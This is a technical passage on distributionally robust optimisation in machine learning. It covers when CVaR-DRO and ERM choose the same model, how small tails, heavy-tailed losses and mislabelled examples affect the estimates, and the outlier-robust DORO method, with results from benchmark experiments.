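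Londschien proves that, under a linear model of how the data arises, the objective equals the worst-case loss over an explicit set of shifts. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment and γ is at least 1, the set contains every shift in the training data. The guarantee uses the average noise across environments, so it does not bound the total loss in an unusually noisy environment. If all environments are equally noisy and γ = 1, the method has the same solutions as group-level CVaR-DRO.

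In a simulation with one noisy and one shifted environment, each with 10% of the data, group-level CVaR-DRO did worse than ordinary anchor regression because it favoured the noisy environment. CVaR anchor regression could do better than ordinary anchor regression in both the common and the shifted environment when α and γ were lowered together.

Londschien also predicted New York taxi fares, treating 261 pickup zones as environments, and trained the models on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. For linear models, boosted trees and a neural network, lowering α and γ together reduced the average loss in the worst tenth of zones while the overall loss stayed similar. The baseline was ordinary anchor regression, so the result supports using a tail average but doesn't test the advantage over group-level CVaR-DRO on noisy data.

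Noise can still affect the estimate of $\mu_e^2$. With $n_e$ examples from an environment, the estimate is too high by $\sigma_e^2/n_e$ on average. Having only ten examples from the noisy minority would inflate its estimated systematic error by 3 on average, and the search might select a small, noisy environment for that reason alone. Subtracting an estimate of the excess corrects the bias but makes the objective non-convex.

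## Proofs that CVaR-DRO and ERM can choose the same model

In most of the examples so far, CVaR-DRO and ERM chose different models. ERM could sometimes reach the CVaR-DRO solution, but only on a reweighted mixture of the data. Under stronger assumptions, the two methods choose the same model from the same data. This can happen because the loss only counts errors, because the model fits every training example, or because gradient descent ends at the same parameters however the examples were weighted during training.

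### When the loss only counts errors

The *zero-one loss* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate, e. For this loss,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left\{1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right\}$$

The proof starts by sorting the n examples from highest to lowest loss, which puts the en wrong predictions first. The search gives these the most weight allowed, up to 1/(αn) each. If en is at least αn, they take all the weight and the CVaR is 1. Otherwise their total weight is en/(αn) = e/α, and the remaining weight goes to examples with zero loss, so the CVaR is e/α.

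The right-hand side never falls as e rises, so a classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, at every α. It makes no difference which examples the classifier gets wrong. For example, take two classifiers and 1,000 examples, 50 of them from a minority:

| | Errors in the majority | Errors in the minority | Error rate | Minority error rate | Zero-one CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
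| First classifier | 0 | 30 | 3% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Second classifier | 38 | 2 | 4% | 4% | 0.8 |

The first classifier has the lower CVaR, but it misclassifies most of the minority. The guarantee for groups still holds, since neither group's error rate exceeds the CVaR.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the equivalence for φ-divergence sets, which include chi-squared sets. For these sets too, the weight that the search can move onto the wrong predictions depends only on the number of wrong predictions. The short proof for CVaR is from *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021).

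The result affects how developers choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who picks the settings with the lowest worst-case error rate will pick the ones with the lowest ordinary error rate.

When α is small, CVaR may not distinguish between classifiers. If every available classifier has an error rate of at least α, they all have a CVaR of 1. Covering the rarest group in Waterbirds requires an α of about 1.2%, and at that level a classifier with a 2% error rate has the same CVaR as one that is always wrong.

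#### Criterion collapse

The zero-one loss takes only two values, so a single number, the error rate, describes its whole distribution. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows how far the consequences extend. *Criterion collapse* means that optimising one criterion automatically optimises another. With zero-one loss, a classifier that minimises the error rate also minimises every quantile of the loss, and every criterion of the form

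$$C(L) = \min_{\theta} \big\{ \theta + \mathbb{E}[\rho(L - \theta)] \big\}$$

where L is the loss, θ is now a threshold and ρ is any function that never decreases. CVaR has this form, with ρ(u) = (u)₊/α and θ in the role of η. So does *tilted ERM*, which emphasises high losses by averaging their exponentials.

If ρ is strictly increasing, as in tilted ERM, the two criteria have exactly the same minimisers. CVaR allows ties because its ρ is flat below zero.

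Other criteria can also reduce to a function of the error rate e, but one that does not always favor fewer errors. The variance of the zero-one loss is e(1 − e), which is as low for a classifier with 95% errors as for one with 5%.

### What changes with cross-entropy

The zero-one loss has zero gradient almost everywhere, so classifiers are usually trained with a substitute such as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can take many values, so the formula above doesn't apply to it. Models trained with ERM and CVaR-DRO can then predict different probabilities even when they predict the same labels.

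Suppose that every example has the same input, and 80% of the labels are positive. ERM predicts a positive label with probability 80%. At α = 0.5, negative labels can make up 40% of the worst-case half of the data, so CVaR-DRO predicts a positive label with probability 60%. Both models therefore classify every example as positive. But at α = 0.4 or less, CVaR-DRO gives both labels a probability of 50%.

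Hu and colleagues prove a general version of the agreement between DRO and ERM for smooth φ-divergence sets. They assume that the model can represent any function, and they use the true distribution instead of a finite sample. Under these assumptions, for common classification losses, some DRO solution predicts the most likely label for every input, as ERM does.

They also prove a result for limited models and finite data, for losses on a single numerical output, as in two-class problems. Every stationary point of the DRO problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a *steeper* loss, meaning one whose gradient is the original gradient times a factor that never falls as the loss rises, so high losses count for more.

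For CVaR, the dual formula gives the steeper loss directly. With η fixed at its optimal value, CVaR-DRO is ERM with the loss (ℓ − η)₊/α. Training on this loss still favors the most likely label under the training distribution, as long as an example on the decision boundary has some weight. In a two-class problem, the cross-entropy at the boundary is log 2, or about 0.69, so η must be below this value. In the example with 80% positive labels, η is 0.51 at α = 0.5 and reaches 0.69 at α = 0.4, where the loss no longer favors either label.

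Holland proves that collapse is unavoidable for two-class problems if the model can represent any function and ρ is strictly increasing. The result covers tilted ERM but not CVaR, whose ρ is partly flat. Because of this flat part, a model can have the lowest possible CVaR without having the lowest error rate.

With a limited model, ERM and CVaR-DRO can choose opposite labels. In an example from Holland, only two classifiers are available, and each always contradicts the other. Suppose that 95% of the data lies at two points close to the decision boundary and 5% at a distant outlier. With suitable coordinates, the losses are:

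| | Loss on the 95% | Loss on the outlier | Average loss | CVaR at α = 0.09 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.13 (right) | 4.02 (wrong) | 0.32 | 2.29 | 5% |
| Second classifier | 2.13 (wrong) | 0.02 (right) | 2.02 | 2.13 | 95% |

ERM chooses the first classifier. CVaR-DRO chooses the second, because its mistakes are less confident. The second classifier is also worse by the zero-one CVaR, which is 1 compared with 0.56 for the first. So a low CVaR of the cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a low CVaR of the errors.

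Holland also trained neural networks on four image data sets, trying ten settings for each method and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy was essentially the same for CVaR, chi-squared DRO, tilted ERM and two methods with non-monotonic criteria. The setting selected for tilted ERM always made it ordinary ERM. For CVaR, the selected tail fractions averaged between 0.54 and 0.86, depending on the data set. However, choosing by average accuracy favours settings close to ERM, and the experiment did not measure accuracy on separate groups.

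### Choosing between models at random

The zero-one formula assumes a *deterministic* classifier, which always gives the same label for the same input. A randomised classifier can have an expected loss between 0 and 1 on a single example, so its CVaR can depend on more than its average loss.

Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same example. Each classifier has a 10%-CVaR of 1. But if the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no example has an error probability above 0.2, so the CVaR drops to 0.2 while the average accuracy stays at 90%.

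More generally, randomising never raises the zero-one CVaR if the average error rate e stays the same. Each example has a weight of at most 1/(αn), so the weighted error can't exceed e/α, and it can't exceed 1 either. A deterministic classifier always reaches the lower of these limits, whereas a randomised one can stay below both.

Randomising spreads the same number of errors over more examples. In the example with five classifiers, a majority vote would be better, because it would be right every time. A majority vote is itself a deterministic classifier, so its low CVaR comes entirely from its low error rate.

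#### Boosting

To build a useful set of classifiers, Zhai and colleagues adapt *boosting*, which trains a series of models and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong:

1. Train the first model with equal weights on all examples.
2. Within the CVaR limit of 1/(αn), find the weights that make the error of the best model so far as high as possible.
3. Train a new model with these weights, and repeat from the second step.
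4. Choose how often to use each model so that the random choice has the lowest zero-one CVaR on validation data.

The second and fourth steps are dual linear programs. On the same data, choosing weights to maximize the lowest weighted error of any single model gives the same value as choosing randomly among the models with probabilities that minimize the CVaR. A new model can therefore lower the CVaR only if it has a lower error under the current weights than every existing model.

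This version needs a new series of models for every α. Zhai and colleagues' main algorithm avoids this by making each example's weight grow exponentially with the number of models that got it wrong, so only the last step depends on α.

The guarantee assumes that the learner can reach a weighted error of g or less for any weights on the examples. Then even choosing one of the models uniformly at random gives a training CVaR of at most g + δ after a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/δ², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1, this means more than 500 models.

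The experiments used 50 or 100 models on each of four data sets: COMPAS, CelebA and two collections of small photographs. At small α, the boosted classifiers had a much lower zero-one CVaR than ERM on test data. At large α, the last step put almost all the probability on the first model, which came from ERM, so the results were nearly the same as ERM's. Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as ERM because each started from a partly trained network.

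Performance on the tail improved, but accuracy on the majority fell. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people can exploit a random decision by asking again. For example, someone could keep applying for a credit card until they get a model that approves the application.

### Narrower candidate sets

The equivalence also depends on the search being free to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by sorting the examples into categories, such as class labels or the places where the data was collected. The search can change how common each category is, but not which examples count within it. For a small set of the chi-squared type with radius δ, the worst-case error rate is then

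$$e + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z (e_z - e)^2}$$

where $p_z$ is the share of category z and $e_z$ is its error rate. Unlike the CVaR formula, this expression penalises a classifier that makes most of its errors in one category. In the earlier table, it gives the second classifier the lower worst-case error once δ is above about 0.006, because that classifier has the same error rate in both groups.

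Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of DRO with linear classifiers on eight data sets, using another φ-divergence. DRO with free weights had a higher average error rate than ERM on all eight. DRO with the classes as categories reduced the worst-case error over changes in class proportions on seven. On Adult, a data set of census records, it reduced this worst-case error from ERM's 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. DRO with free weights had the same worst-case error as ERM on Adult.

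Marginal DRO can consider a narrower set of distributions than example-level CVaR-DRO. But when the input determines the label, the two methods are the same, so the zero-one equivalence still applies.

If we use categories, we again have to choose them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any division of the data into groups contains at least one group whose omission from group DRO has one of two effects. Either the ERM model is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

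When there are only two groups and group DRO has a lower loss than ERM on the one listed group, it must have a higher loss on the other. Otherwise, its average loss would be lower than ERM's, which is impossible because ERM minimizes average loss. The result does not imply that DRO harms every omitted group.

### Models that fit every training example

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to predict every training label almost perfectly, which is called *interpolation*. CVaR-DRO then has little left to improve. Because of the 1/α limit on the weights,

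$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \times \text{average loss}$$

If the average training loss is 0.0001, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The same bound holds for group DRO, with the smallest group's share of the data in place of α. A model that fits all the training data is therefore close to optimal for ERM, CVaR-DRO and group DRO.

The model may still do badly on new data from some groups, because it may have learned a general rule for the majority and memorised the exceptions. Its training losses would look the same if it had learned a rule that works for every group.

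#### Sagawa and colleagues' experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, on telling blond from dark hair in CelebA photographs, and on MultiNLI, the sentence task with negation words. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on the two image tasks and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 CelebA training images show blond men, and the smallest group in MultiNLI has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

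With standard settings and training to convergence, ERM reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on even the worst group of each task. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Group DRO did no better, even though it had the group label of every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from fitting everything. One way was to strengthen the L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters by adding a multiple of their squared size to the loss. They made it 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other way was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. These were the worst-group test accuracies:

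| Task | ERM, strong penalty | Group DRO, strong penalty | ERM, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation made ERM much worse on the rare groups in the image tasks. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.7% even in training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The two methods produced very different models once neither could fit all the data, because ERM fit the smallest groups poorly. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was only one to three points below ERM's.

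A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Regularisation also did not remove the difference between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty and group DRO, that difference was still 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 for the largest.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) provides newer evidence from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. It tests a group-reweighting method with different strengths of L2 regularisation. With stronger regularisation, the range of validation losses across groups narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

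These experiments all used labelled groups. The interpolation argument applies equally to CVaR-DRO, but regularisation may not produce the same gains, because CVaR-DRO weights individual examples and can upweight hard or mislabelled ones instead of rare groups.

Smaller models may not fit all their training data. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, note that the difference between easy and hard examples almost disappears in a large network that classifies everything correctly. SharpDRO, a method that emphasises the most heavily corrupted images, had previously done well with such networks, but when they tested it with a much smaller one, its accuracy averaged over corruption levels fell sharply. Results from networks that fit all their training data are therefore a poor guide to how robust training will behave in models that can't.

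### Why gradient descent can end at the same point

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in some settings, changing the weights does not change which model gradient descent finds. Interpolation alone doesn't prove that CVaR-DRO and ERM find the same model, because many models may fit the training data and changing the weights might lead gradient descent to a different one.

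They consider any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses, where the weights can change at every step. They call this *generalised reweighting*. It includes ERM, fixed weights, group DRO and CVaR-DRO.

Start with a linear model that predicts θ·x and has a squared loss. With weights $q_i^{(t)}$ at step t and step size γ, the update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

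Each step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to θ, and the weights affect only the sizes of those multiples. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, θ can reach exactly one point in this way that fits every example. So if the training loss goes to zero, θ must converge to that point, which depends on the data and the starting parameters but not on the weights.

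For example, take three parameters that start at zero and two training examples. The input (1, 0, 1) has the target 3, and the input (0, 1, 1) has the target 0. The parameters (3, 0, 0) and (2, −1, 1) both fit the data perfectly, but only (2, −1, 1) is a combination of the inputs, since it equals twice the first input minus the second. Both ERM and CVaR-DRO therefore reach (2, −1, 1) if they bring the training loss to zero.

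Zhai and colleagues checked the result by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. The model converged to the same parameters whether it was trained with ERM, with fixed example weights that balanced the two digits, or with group DRO.

#### Neural networks and the zero weights of CVaR

The result extends to fully connected neural networks with very wide layers. The parameters of such a network barely move during training, so it behaves almost like a linear model. For squared loss, the final predictions of generalised reweighting and ERM on any test input differ by at most a constant times $m^{-1/4}$, where m is the width of the layers.

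This theorem also assumes that each example's weight converges to a limit greater than zero. *Contextures* (2025), which later revisits the result, explains that a positive limit means training never deletes the example.

Exact CVaR-DRO doesn't meet this assumption, because it gives zero weight to every example outside the tail. Its weights also may not settle, because examples can keep moving in and out of the tail. The theorem for wide networks therefore doesn't directly cover exact CVaR-DRO, even though Zhai and colleagues list CVaR as an example of DRO.

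The theorem for linear models does cover CVaR-DRO, because the theorem only requires the average training loss to go to zero. The average loss never exceeds the CVaR, so it also goes to zero if CVaR-DRO brings its own objective to zero.

#### Classification

With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, a linear model that separates the classes can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters grow without limit. Under the same assumptions about the weights, Zhai and colleagues show that every reweighting method makes the direction of the parameters converge to that of the *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The position of this boundary doesn't depend on the weights.

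Unlike reweighting, deleting examples can move the boundary if the nearest ones are removed. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) confirms that giving a rare class more weight or repeating its examples does not change the endpoint, and instead analyses undersampling, which discards examples from the common classes. Undersampling can lower the error on the worst class, but it also has drawbacks.

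### Regularisation, early stopping and other ways out

An L2 penalty can make the endpoint depend on the weights on the training examples, because the model must balance its fit to the data against the size of its parameters. Zhai and colleagues (2022) study a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters, again for very wide networks. They show that if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. The penalty can therefore change the predictions substantially only if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit to the training data.

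This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' results. The six-digit experiment showed the same pattern. All three methods still fitted the data and reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 the training loss stayed above zero and the parameters differed.

For two-class problems with logistic loss, a model trained with a weak penalty predicts the same labels as a max-margin model, except for inputs close to the max-margin model's decision boundary. This result also assumes positive limiting weights.

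The theorems without a penalty describe the model after unlimited training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier exponentially slowly, even for linear models. Training usually stops long before reaching it, while the weights can still affect the result. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

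Another way to preserve the effect of the weights is to train fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, with more examples than that layer has parameters. The model can't fit every example, so the choice of weights affects which model training produces.

*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that ERM with suitably chosen weights can have error bounds tighter by a constant factor than those of ordinary ERM in selected regions of the data. This doesn't contradict the theorems on gradient descent, which compare the final parameters in models large enough to fit all the data. The weights are designed to tighten the bounds, whereas CVaR-DRO chooses its weights by searching for the highest losses.

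Zhai and colleagues suggest changing what determines the endpoint of training. More training data or a better pretrained starting point would change it directly. Some classification losses also require a larger margin for smaller groups, which moves the boundary away from them. One can also replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly for confident correct predictions. For linear classifiers, the final boundary then depends on the example weights even after unlimited training.

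## How small tails, extreme losses and wrong labels affect the method

Most of the results so far concern either the true distribution or the training examples alone. In practice, CVaR-DRO estimates the worst part of the distribution from a sample of n examples, and only about αn of them fall in that part. A few extreme losses or wrong labels can therefore strongly affect the trained model.

### How many examples count

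If a fixed model's losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average loss in a sample of 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01. At α = 0.01, the true CVaR is about 5.6, and its estimate from the same sample has a standard error of about 0.14. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take about two million examples.

The tail contains only 100 examples, and averaging their losses would alone give a standard error of 0.1. Having to estimate where the worst 1% begins adds about as much uncertainty again.

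*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) makes precise the idea that αn is the effective sample size. It embeds an ordinary learning problem with about αn examples in a CVaR problem with n examples, so the CVaR problem is at least as hard as the ordinary one. The paper is about differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. With a privacy parameter ε of at most 1 (smaller means more private), the effective sample size falls further, to εαn. At ε = 0.1, the 10,000 examples above have an effective sample size of ten.

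If no loss can exceed some limit B, the error in the estimated CVaR is at most of order

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha n}}$$

A share α of the losses exceed the threshold η, each by at most B, so the variance of the excess is at most αB². The dual formula divides the excess by α, which changes this limit to B²/α. Averaging over n examples reduces it to B²/(αn), and the square root of that is the bound above. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) credits this dependence on α to work from 2007 and 2010. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper also tightens the limit on how far the true CVaR can exceed the estimate to roughly √(C/(αn)), where C is the true CVaR, so a model's CVaR can be estimated more precisely when it is low.

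### Losses without an upper limit

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because the loss on a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the average of the losses raised to the power 1 + λ is at most M for every model, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this limits the average squared loss. Smaller values of λ allow heavier tails, including losses with infinite variance.

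Let θ̂ be the model with the lowest CVaR on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its CVaR on the true distribution satisfies

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{C_\lambda M^{1-r}}{\alpha} \left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Here D is d log n + log(1/δ), where d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. The factor $C_\lambda$ depends only on λ. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound requires four times as much data at λ = 1 and eight times at λ = 0.5.

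Because the tail fraction α is now outside the root, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 10, compared with about 3.2 for bounded losses. At λ = 1, offsetting this increase takes 100 times as much data, rather than 10 times as much.

Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every learning method, with the same powers of α and n up to logarithms. A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the loss is 100 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise, so that the average squared loss is 1. At α = 0.01, the loss of 100 makes up a hundredth of the tail, so the CVaR is 1. But about 37% of samples of 10,000 examples contain no loss of 100, and the CVaR estimated from such a sample is 0. That estimate is off by 1, which equals 1/(α√n), while the estimated average loss is off by only 0.01. The argument for bounded losses fails here because all the variance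 comes from a tiny part of the tail.

### When a single example decides

Estimation error matters most when it changes which model is chosen. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case with two models, A and B, in which A has the lower CVaR on the true distribution by a fixed margin. B's loss is slightly higher than A's on every example with a nonzero loss, except on rare, enormous outcomes between n and 2n, where it is much lower. If the sample contains exactly one such outcome, B has the lower training CVaR, but if that example is replaced with an ordinary one, A does.

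Suppose 920 of 1,000 training examples have zero loss under both models, and B's loss is 0.5 higher than A's on another 79. On the last example, A's loss is 1,500 and B's is about 600. At α = 0.1, B's training CVaR is then about 8.6 lower than A's. If the last example had zero loss under both models, B's CVaR would be about 0.4 higher than A's.

If the losses have finite moments only up to some power p between 1 and 2, the probability of drawing a sample like this is at least of order $n^{1-p}/(\log n)^2$. For p = 1.5, this bound is about 1/√n, ignoring the logarithm, so the probability falls only slowly with more data.

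ERM shares this weakness in Mulumudi and colleagues' construction, although they present it as one that ERM avoids. More than a fraction 1 − α of the losses are zero, so every nonzero loss falls in the tail and CVaR equals the average loss divided by α. ERM would therefore switch between A and B on the same samples, so the result comes from heavy tails rather than from CVaR itself.

In other cases, however, CVaR can be less stable than the average loss. Suppose that one model has a loss of 0.1 on 999 examples and 20 on the last, and that a second model has a loss of 1 on all 1,000. At α = 0.01, the first model's CVaR is 2.09, so CVaR-DRO chooses the second. If the last example's loss were also 0.1, CVaR-DRO would choose the first. ERM chooses the first either way, because its average loss is only 0.12 even when the last example's loss is 20.

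#### Capping losses and taking medians

As a remedy, Mulumudi and colleagues propose a *truncated median-of-means* estimator:

1. Shuffle the examples and split them into blocks.
2. For a given model and threshold η, compute the dual objective η + (ℓ − η)₊/α for each example, and replace any value above a cap with the cap.
3. Average the capped values within each block, and take the median of the block averages.
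4. Choose the model and η for which this median is lowest.

The cap limits how much any one example can contribute, and the median ignores a minority of unlucky blocks. The estimator tolerates an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the examples, up to nearly half, without knowing how the shuffle will come out. For fixed M, the error in the estimated CVaR is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{d \log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}} + \varepsilon^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}\right]$$

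The second term does not shrink with more data. At λ = 1, corrupting 1% of the examples contributes 0.1/α, whatever the sample size.

The method is of little direct use for neural networks because it has to search a fine grid of candidate models, which Mulumudi and colleagues say is feasible only in low dimensions. A simpler version that caps the losses and skips the median works with ordinary gradient methods, but its guarantee covers only uncorrupted data.

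### Wrong labels in the tail

Wrong labels are a more common problem than adversaries. A model that has learned the right answer has a high loss on a mislabeled example, so the inner search selects that example. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, mislabeled examples can make up as much as ε/α of the reweighted data.

For instance, suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, and the classifier can recognise the true class of every input but cannot memorise individual labels. As in the earlier example with 80% positive labels, the reweighting pulls the predictions towards 50%. ERM with cross-entropy gives the true class a probability of 98%, whereas CVaR-DRO gives it 80% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.04, twice the error rate, the probability is only 50%, so the predictions no longer distinguish the two classes. A network that can memorise labels has a different problem,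 because the search makes it memorise the wrong ones first.

#### The COMPAS experiment

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues looked for this effect in the COMPAS data on reoffending. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 people with ERM, CVaR-DRO and chi-squared DRO, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups: white, non-white, male and female. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their training and test losses still fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

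The researchers then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated both steps four times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while the robust methods again became inaccurate and unstable.

The second half of the experiment, which flips labels, is more convincing because it adds only known errors. The first half deletes the fifth of the data with the highest loss, which removes hard examples of every kind, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this may not separate outliers from the rest. ERM's accuracy on COMPAS is only about 69%, so many of the deleted records were probably correct but described people who behaved unpredictably, which is the irreducible noise discussed earlier.

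### DORO

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, ignores the very highest losses before it looks for the worst case. It assumes that the observed data is a mixture

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon \tilde{P}$$

of the clean distribution P and arbitrary outliers $\tilde{P}$. Nobody knows which examples are which, so DORO considers every way of removing a fraction ε of the data and uses the one that leaves the lowest worst-case loss:

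$$\min_{P'} \Big\{ \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P') \;:\; P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde{P}' \text{ for some } \tilde{P}' \Big\}$$

The best choice is always to remove the highest losses. So CVaR-DORO discards the top ε-fraction and averages the worst α-fraction of the rest.

In the earlier ten-loss example (4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), setting ε = 0.1 removes the loss of 4. At α = 0.25, the tail of the other nine contains 2.25 examples, so the objective is (3 + 2 + 0.25 × 1)/2.25 ≈ 2.33, compared with a CVaR of 3.2 for all ten.

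At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of m examples, drops the εm with the highest losses (rounded down) and takes a CVaR step on the rest. At ε = 0.01, a batch therefore needs at least 100 examples before the algorithm drops any. An example dropped in one step can still be used in a later one.

#### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem compares the DORO solution with the best possible CVaR on the clean data. If σ is the root-mean-square loss of the DORO solution on clean data, its CVaR exceeds the minimum by at most

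$$\frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

provided that ε is at least the true share of outliers. Limits on higher moments of the loss improve the dependence on ε from √ε to nearly ε. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better power of ε under the same assumptions. For chi-squared DORO, the best possible power is worse. Like most of the guarantees for these methods, the theorem is about the exact minimiser, which training a neural network may not find.

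A second theorem covers groups. With α equal to the share of the smallest group, and σ now a limit on the root-mean-square loss of every model, the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of

$$3\,\text{CVaR-DORO}_{\alpha,\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

The theorem provides very little information about small groups. A group with a share α of the data cannot have an average loss above σ/√α, because its squared losses would otherwise exceed the total for the whole population. The second expression is lower than this limit only if α is greater than 9ε/(1 − ε). When DORO discards 1% of the data, the theorem adds information only about groups that make up more than about 9% of the data.

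#### Results and training instability

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, on blond hair in the CelebA photographs, and on CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments to classify as toxic or not. The networks were a two-layer network, a ResNet18 and BERT. The last two tasks had 16 overlapping groups each. These are the worst-group test accuracies, averaged over five to ten runs:

| Data set | ERM | CVaR-DRO | CVaR-DORO |
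|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain over ERM is large on CelebA and very small on COMPAS. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals for CVaR-DRO and CVaR-DORO overlap, since the CVaR-DRO interval extends 4.4 points in each direction. Average accuracy on CivilComments was 92.0% for ERM, 89.1% for CVaR-DRO and 90.5% for CVaR-DORO.

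All of these results depended on group labels, because the researchers chose α, ε and the training checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. They also tried choosing by the lowest CVaR or CVaR-DORO loss, which requires no group labels, but found neither satisfactory.

The choice of stopping point matters because accuracy varied so much during training. On CelebA, the standard deviation from one pass through the data to the next was:

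| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 points | 8.6 points |
| CVaR-DRO | 11.5 points | 21.5 points |
| CVaR-DORO | 4.0 points | 16.8 points |

Discarding 1% of the data removed most of the extra variation in average accuracy, but only about a third of the extra variation in worst-group accuracy. Outliers are therefore unlikely to explain all of the variation. Some of the rest may come from the small number of tail examples in each batch.

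### Telling rare groups from errors

DORO works if the outliers have higher losses than the rare groups. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, 20 belong to a rare group and another 20 have wrong labels, and that the model has a loss of 4 on all 40 and 0.1 on the rest. CVaR-DRO treats the two sets identically. DORO with ε = 0.02 discards 20 of the 40, regardless of set, and with ε = 0.04 it discards them all. If the rare group's losses were 5, DORO with ε = 0.02 would discard the whole rare group, which the method is supposed to protect.

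This could have happened on CelebA. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, and DORO with ε = 1% can discard more than that. Worst-group accuracy rose anyway, so the group presumably did not have all the highest losses. At α = 0.2, accuracy on the worst group was highest with ε = 0.5% and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues take 0.5% as a guess at the true noise level, but accuracy may also have fallen because DORO had begun to discard useful examples.

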